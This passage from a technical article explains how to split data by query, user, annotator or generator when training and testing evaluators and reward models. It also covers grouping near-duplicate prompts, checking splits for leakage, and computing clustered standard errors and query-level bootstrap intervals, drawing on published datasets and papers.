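Later researchers working on diagnosis have agreed with them, including Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*. Practice still varies. The review *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* describes two studies that pooled all participants' records before splitting them, one that held out whole participants, and one that didn't report how it split the data.

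For evaluators, holding out whole queries is the right test when queries will be new, which is the position of Saeb's group. If the list of queries is fixed, Little's position is right, and the same queries can appear in both the training and test data.

### Users, annotators and generators

New queries often come from new users, whose needs and phrasing may differ from those of existing ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) allowed for this by splitting InstructGPT's data by user, so that the validation data would contain different uses of the model. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening and limited each customer to about 200 prompts. The paper calls the unit of the split a user in the main text and an organisation in the appendix.

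The reward model's training data had 26,584 customer prompts, an average of 5.35 per customer, and its validation data had 14,399, an average of 27.96. These figures imply about 4,970 customers in training and 515 in validation. Because the validation prompts come from so few customers, the validation score is less precise than the number of prompts suggests.

A split can also hold out annotators. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. A query-level split wouldn't reveal this drop in accuracy if the same annotators had labelled both the training and test sets.

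Naous and colleagues trained a model to imitate users, splitting WildChat by user within each country, with 90% of users in training and 5% each in validation and test. This split tests the model on new users but not on new countries. They also tested it on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 4.33 on the held-out WildChat users and 7.42 on PRISM. This suggests that new users of the same service were an easier test than a new dataset.

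But PRISM may simply be harder to predict. The perplexity of Llama3-8b-Instruct, an assistant used without further training on WildChat, rose by about the same proportion, from 21.40 to 36.29. The base version's perplexity fell from 48.13 to 40.86. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the increase came from the change of users.

Reward models also have to score responses from new generators (the language models that write the responses), because training a language model with a reward model changes its responses. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons from the current best model and retraining the reward model on them, although most of their comparisons came from earlier models. A query-level split with the same generators on both sides can't measure how accurately a reward model scores a new generator's responses. A new generator's responses can also have different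 base rates from those an evaluator has learned, as the hallucination rates on RAGTruth showed. Holding out all responses by the newest model, along with whole queries, is a closer test.

### What a stricter split costs

Stricter splits leave less data for training. Suppose every generator has answered every query, and a developer wants to test on new queries from new generators. Holding out 20% of each leaves 64% of rows for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% pair a held-out query with a training generator, or the reverse, and can't be used for either.

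Holding out whole queries makes the training data less varied, so the held-out score can underestimate how well an evaluator will perform once the developer retrains it on all the data. In Saeb and colleagues' activity data, the error was 9% when the training set included half of the 30 people and about 7% when it included 29. More folds reduce this bias, but Varoquaux warns against holding out a single item at a time, because tiny test sets measure error poorly. The usual advice is to test on 10–20% of the data and repeat the split several times.

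Holding out large units also makes the score less certain. In the 2013 contest's science test, the 4,562 answers from unseen domains came from only three domains. Rabinowicz and Rosset add that holding out one cluster at a time can bias the estimate when clusters differ greatly in size, as the prompts in Jeon and colleagues' safety data do.

Changing several things at once makes a low score hard to interpret. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* describes a stress detector trained on laboratory data from women who weren't pregnant and then applied outside the laboratory. If such a detector fails, the cause could be the change of people or the change of setting. Testing each change separately, as in the 2013 contest, is more informative.

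The table matches common uses to the unit that a developer should hold out.

| Intended use | Hold out | Can appear on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Grading new students' answers to fixed exam questions | All answers by some students | Questions |
| Judging new models on one benchmark's prompts | All responses by some models | Prompts |
| Scoring responses to new queries of a familiar kind | Whole queries, with their near-duplicates | Topics, users and generators |
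| Scoring future traffic from existing users | The most recent period | Users, and queries that recur naturally |
| Serving new customers | All data from some users or organisations | Topics and generators |
| Working on new subjects | Whole topics or domains | Generators |
| Training the next language model with a reward model | Whole queries and all responses by the newest model | Topics |
| Predicting the preferences of people who labelled no training data | Whole queries and all labels by some annotators | Topics and generators |

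## How is a query-level split built, checked and reported?

Building a query-level split takes five steps, and the order matters. The steps below hold out whole queries, but the same procedure works for holding out users or annotators.

1. Normalise every prompt by removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. Give each distinct result an identifier, and copy it to every row with that prompt.
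2. Link prompts that are near-duplicates, using the text or embedding comparisons described earlier. Also link prompts with a known relation, such as translations of the same question.
3. Put linked prompts in the same group. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong together, even if A and C have no direct link. In graph terms, the groups are the connected components.
4. Assign whole groups to training, validation and test, keeping the share of each label similar across the three.
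5. Only then build pairs, add augmented rows, fit the preprocessing and tune the evaluator.

A short program can do the third step. It starts with every prompt in its own group, then goes through the links one at a time and merges the two groups each link connects. A simple method for the fourth step is to place the groups from largest to smallest, putting each one where it brings the row counts and label shares closest to their targets. The small groups come last because they can correct the imbalance the large ones leave.

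Making pairs and paraphrases is the fifth and last step because those made before the split can end up on both sides of it. Making them earlier is safe only if each new row inherits its prompt's identifier. Chakravorty had the three paraphrases of each paragraph before splitting the data, but each carried its source paragraph's identifier.

Preprocessing can also carry information from the test set into training. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* rescaled activations before training probes and computed the scaling from the training fold alone. Any model that helps produce the final score should also be trained only on training data. Chakravorty scored each rewritten paragraph partly with a classifier that estimates whether the target author wrote it, and trained that classifier only on the 414 training paragraphs.

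### When similar prompts form a chain

Links between prompts can form long chains. Consider these four questions:

- How long do I boil an egg?
- How long do I boil a potato?
- How long do I bake a potato?
- How long do I bake a cake?

Each question differs from the next by one main word, so a loose similarity threshold would link them all. The first and last would share a group, although one is about boiling eggs and the other about baking cakes. In a large dataset, such chains can join most of the prompts into one group, which makes a balanced split impossible.

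This can happen suddenly as a developer loosens the threshold. In a large random graph, a giant group appears once the average point has more than one link. Links between prompts aren't random, so the turning point will be different, but the developer should always check the size of the largest group before assigning any group to a split.

If a shared template or stock phrase links the prompts in a group, a stricter threshold may break the group up but will miss more paraphrases. Having a language model confirm each link is slower but loses fewer true duplicates. The developer could also put the whole giant group in training. This prevents leakage, but the test set then contains only unusual prompts, so its score may be a poor measure of performance on common ones.

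In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) describe another solution, which they tested on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides (short protein chains that kill or inhibit microbes). They divide a giant group into communities, whose items have many links to each other and few to items outside, and assign whole communities to training or test. They then delete every training item that still has a link to a test item, which leaves the test set intact.

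They expect few of these deletions, but the training, validation and test sets in their experiments average 8,869 peptides in total, which suggests that they lost about a fifth of the data. The method needs only a measure of similarity, so it should also work for prompts, although they didn't test it on text.

Lavertu and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to match the intended use. The developer samples the data the model will receive after release and measures how close each item is to its nearest training item. The right threshold makes the test items about as close to the training data as the sampled items are. If users often send slight variations of old prompts, a split that removes every such variation makes the test harder than real use.

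### Validation data and early stopping

Developers use a validation set to choose an evaluator's settings and to decide when to stop training, usually once the validation score stops improving. This set must not share any groups with the training or test data.

If the validation set shares queries with the training data, memorising those queries raises the validation score. The developer may then train for too long and choose settings that favour memorising queries over judging the text. The final test score would still be correct, but the developer would have chosen a worse evaluator.

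If the validation set shares queries with the test set, the developer is partly choosing settings for the test queries, and the test score is likely to be too high.

Lavertu and colleagues avoid both problems by running their procedure twice, first to separate the test set and then to divide the remaining data into training and validation sets. Cross-validation for choosing settings needs the same grouping. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin's study of whether probes can predict correct answers, chose its probes' settings by cross-validation grouped by question, with the test questions excluded.

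### Three released examples

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP, 2023) has 385,563 comparisons between two comments on the same Reddit post, labelled by which comment readers preferred. It divides the posts in each of 18 forums into 90% for training, 5% for validation and 5% for test, so all comparisons from a post stay in the same split. Each post has up to 50 collected comments, which could give up to 1,225 comparisons. Because the number of comparisons varies by post, the test share of comparisons ranges from 3.2% in the baking forum to 7.0% in the physics forum.

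This split doesn't deal with near-duplicates, which the collection method makes likely. The dataset's makers took the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each forum and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each one. Many closely related questions therefore probably entered the dataset under different identifiers, and some will have landed on opposite sides of the split.

PRM800K is a dataset for training reward models that check each step of a mathematical solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They split the data by problem, so all the solutions to a problem and their steps stay in the same split.

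"Let's Verify Step by Step" took the problems for its PRM800K dataset from MATH, a benchmark with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Because the dataset would contain several solutions to each problem, there was a concern about overfitting to the 7,500. The paper therefore moved 4,500 test problems into training and kept the other 500, chosen at random, as the new test set. The training data for a reward model trained on all of PRM800K thus includes 90% of MATH's standard test problems, so leakage will contaminate its score on the full test set.

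Lightman and colleagues also tried to remove MATH problems from their extra pre-training text by matching strings, but they warn that rephrased problems may remain. As a further check, they tested their reward model on exam questions released after they had compiled the pre-training data. Using the model to choose among 100 solutions to each question gave a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

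Jeon and colleagues had 563,216 rows from 9,968 prompts for their safety judges. They gave all rows with the same question text one identifier, regardless of the model, attack style or sampling temperature. They then divided the data into five folds with StratifiedGroupKFold, a scikit-learn tool that keeps groups whole and gives each fold a similar share of harmful responses. The folds average about 2,000 prompts and 113,000 rows each.

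Reworded versions of the same question may still have crossed between folds. The prompts came from 14 sources, and Jeon and colleagues took only a sample from some of them because those sources overlapped with others.

### Checking the split

No single check finds every problem.

| Check | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count the groups that appear on both sides, which must be zero | Errors in the code or the identifiers | Can't find near-duplicates that have no link |
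| Find the nearest training prompt to each test prompt | Near-duplicates that the grouping missed | Depends on the similarity measure |
| Train a baseline that sees only the query | Labels that the query gives away | Doesn't show whether the evaluator uses this information |
| Compare scores on seen and unseen queries | Memory of training queries | The two sets may differ in difficulty |

A developer should count crossings by normalised text as well as by identifier, because a count by identifier alone will miss copies of a prompt that have different identifiers. Kirin's code checks that no question crosses the split. Crossings affected 195 mathematics items in an earlier version of the study.

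Lavertu and colleagues' experiment shows why the nearest-neighbour check is useful. They compared *Refnd* with MMseqs2, a standard program for clustering proteins, and set both to separate peptides more than 50% identical. The check showed that many test peptides in the MMseqs2 split still had a relative above that threshold in the training set, while few did in the *Refnd* split. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured potency when all three training sets were the same size.

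| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| *Refnd* | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network looked clearly better under the random split but lost its advantage under the strictest one. A developer should also read the closest pairs of prompts.

The query-only baseline measures how much of the query effect remains after a clean split. Kirin's study used a probe on a language model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic questions to predict whether its answer would be correct. On 599 questions, the probe's AUROC was 75.8%, compared with 51.5% for the model's confidence in those tokens. But a query-only baseline using just the prompt's length and the number of reasoning steps the question required reached 68.6%.

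Kirin then repeated the test on 1,164 new questions, with the analysis fixed in advance. A baseline that combined token confidence with features of the question reached 68.1%, and the probe reached 68.3%. Using both gave 73.4%, which is 5.3 points above the baseline (95% interval −0.6 to 10.9). But the probe wasn't relying on question difficulty alone, because when one answer to a question was correct and another was wrong, it scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs.

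To compare seen and unseen queries, a developer holds back some responses to training queries and scores them alongside responses to new queries. Differences in difficulty can distort the result, as they did in Gupta's purchase records and, similarly, in the peptide data. On one random split, the neural network's correlation was 0.729 for peptides with a close relative in training and 0.498 for those without one. That 0.23 gap is larger than the 0.16 drop from the random split to *Refnd*.

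One way to remove the difference in difficulty is to train two copies of the evaluator, each on a different half of the queries, and test both on held-out responses to all the queries. Only one copy has then been trained on each query.

An evaluator can pass a grouping check and still fail on reworded queries. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* trained probes to distinguish models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on wrong answers to the same questions. Keeping both answers to a question in the same fold lowered AUROC by less than 0.7 points for most models, and by 1.9 points at most. But AUROC fell to near chance on paraphrases of the questions.

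Another useful test is to shuffle the training labels, which should reduce the evaluator to chance. When Kirin did this with probes that pick the best of several answers, they were still right 33–42% of the time. Chance was 28%, and Kirin couldn't find the reason for the gap. The probes trained on real labels therefore needed to beat those trained on shuffled labels, not just chance.

### Why the error bars are too narrow

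Even with a query-level split, test responses to the same query are not independent. An evaluator that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others, so ten responses to one query provide less information about the evaluator's accuracy than ten responses to different queries.

Suppose the test set has Q queries with m responses each, or n = Qm responses in total. Let each response have a score, such as 1 if the evaluator judges it correctly and 0 if not. The scores have variance σ², and the scores of two responses to the same query have correlation ρ. The sum of one query's scores has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

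mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the queries are independent, the variance of the average score over the whole test set is therefore

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the usual formula for n independent responses. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases.

With 200 queries, ten responses each and a within-query correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 2,000 responses carry about as much information as 540 independent ones, and the standard error is √3.7 ≈ 1.92 times as large as the usual formula gives. For an evaluator with 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.7 points. A 95% interval computed with the usual formula would contain the true value only about 69% of the time.

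The correlation ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between queries. If the evaluator's accuracy on individual queries is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, ρ is one third. The table shows the effective number of cases for 200 queries.

| Responses per query | Total responses | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 800 | 615 | 421 | 258 |
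| 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | 541 | 274 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1,695 | 637 | 283 |
| No limit | No limit | 2,000 | 667 | 286 |

The effective number of cases cannot exceed Q/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, raising the number of responses per query from 10 to 50 takes five times as many labels but increases the effective number by only 18%. Doubling the number of queries doubles the effective number.

When queries have different numbers of responses, those with the most responses have the most influence on the design effect. It is then 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the sum of the squared numbers of responses divided by the total number of responses. Jeon and colleagues' data have about 56 rows per prompt on average, but M is about 95 because most rows come from prompts with about 99 each. If ρ were 0.3, the 563,216 rows would give about as much information as 19,000 independent ones.

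### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. Let s_qi be the score of response i to query q, s̄ the average score, and SE the usual standard error. Then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_q Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_qi − s̄)(s_qj − s̄).

The extra term sums the products of deviations for each pair of responses to the same query. If the responses tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the responses are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel. When every query has the same number of responses, a developer can get nearly the same result by averaging the scores for each query and applying the usual formula to those Q averages.

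Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks whose questions come in clusters. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
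| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM has ten versions of each question, so a ratio of 1.88 implies that ρ is about 0.28, close to the value in the example above. DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Clustering makes little difference for RACE-H.

### Resampling by query

AUROC isn't an average of separate scores, so Miller's formula doesn't apply to it directly. A bootstrap that resamples queries works for almost any measure:

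1. Draw Q queries at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the responses to each one, as many times as it was drawn, and calculate the measure.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Kirin's study calculated its intervals this way, with 10,000 draws in its main analyses. It compared pairs of predictors on the same draws, so an unusually hard set of questions affected both scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library with a function that resamples whole clusters.

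Resampling by query doesn't always widen the interval much. Across all 237 pairs of correct and wrong answers in Kirin's second test, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 71% of the time, with an interval from 64.6% to 76.7%. Treating the pairs as independent would give about 65.1% to 76.7%. Each question had fewer than two pairs on average, so clustering could have little effect.

Both methods need a reasonable number of queries. The usual formula for error bars relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a benchmark of 20 questions. When responses are clustered by query, the relevant count is the number of queries, so 2,000 responses to 20 queries are still a small sample.

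Comparing evaluators takes many queries. Under plausible assumptions, Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models. TruthfulQA has fewer questions than that, and a query-level split would set aside only some of them for testing.

These intervals don't include the variation that comes from training the evaluator on different queries, so researchers also repeat the split. Lavertu and colleagues used ten different splits.

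### A correct split and correct error bars are separate

Changing the split corrects the score, and clustering corrects the estimate of its uncertainty. Neither can replace the other.

In the earlier example, there are 100 queries with ten responses each. Half the queries have nine bad responses, and the other half have one bad response. The evaluator has learned the base rates of its training queries but can't judge responses. It labels every response to an unfamiliar query bad, so its true accuracy on new queries is 50%. The table shows typical results for a test set of 200 responses.

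| Split | Score | 95% interval, responses treated as independent | 95% interval, clustered by query |
|---|---|---|---|
| By row | 90% | 86–94% | 86–94% |
| By query | 50% | 43–57% | 32–68% |

The row-level split gives a narrow interval around the wrong accuracy. Clustering doesn't change this interval, because the evaluator is about 90% accurate on every query under that split, so there is no variation between queries to account for.

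Under the query-level split, the score is right on average, but the 200 test responses come from only 20 queries. The evaluator is 90% accurate on some queries and 10% accurate on others, so the score depends heavily on which ones the developer held out. A confidence interval that treats the 200 responses as independent would miss the true accuracy in about 45% of such splits.

### What a paper should state

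Readers can judge a test score only if they know how the researchers divided the data. A paper should state:

- what the evaluator is for, and which unit the researchers held out as a result;
- how they normalised and linked the prompts, including the similarity threshold, the size of the largest group and the number of rows they deleted;
- how many queries, groups and rows are in each part, the share of each label, and the largest number of rows from one query;
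- which data they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training;
- the results of the checks, including the query-only baseline, and the within-query AUROC where the data allow it;
- whether the error bars treat queries or responses as independent, with an interval for the difference between any two evaluators they compare.

Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so readers can see when a large test set comes from few queries.

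The researchers should also publish the list of queries in each part, because a description of the method may not be enough to reproduce the split. Scikit-learn's GroupKFold doesn't fix the order of equally large groups, so the same code can produce different folds on different machines. When Kirin tried 31 random orders, the 5.3-point improvement ranged from 5.2 to 6.4 points, and its interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31.

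Publishing each row's query identifier and score lets other people calculate the error bars. Chandrahas re-examined a ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Only the overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' results as independent. Scores for each question would have allowed a more sensitive paired comparison, which might have shown that some of those three gaps were real.
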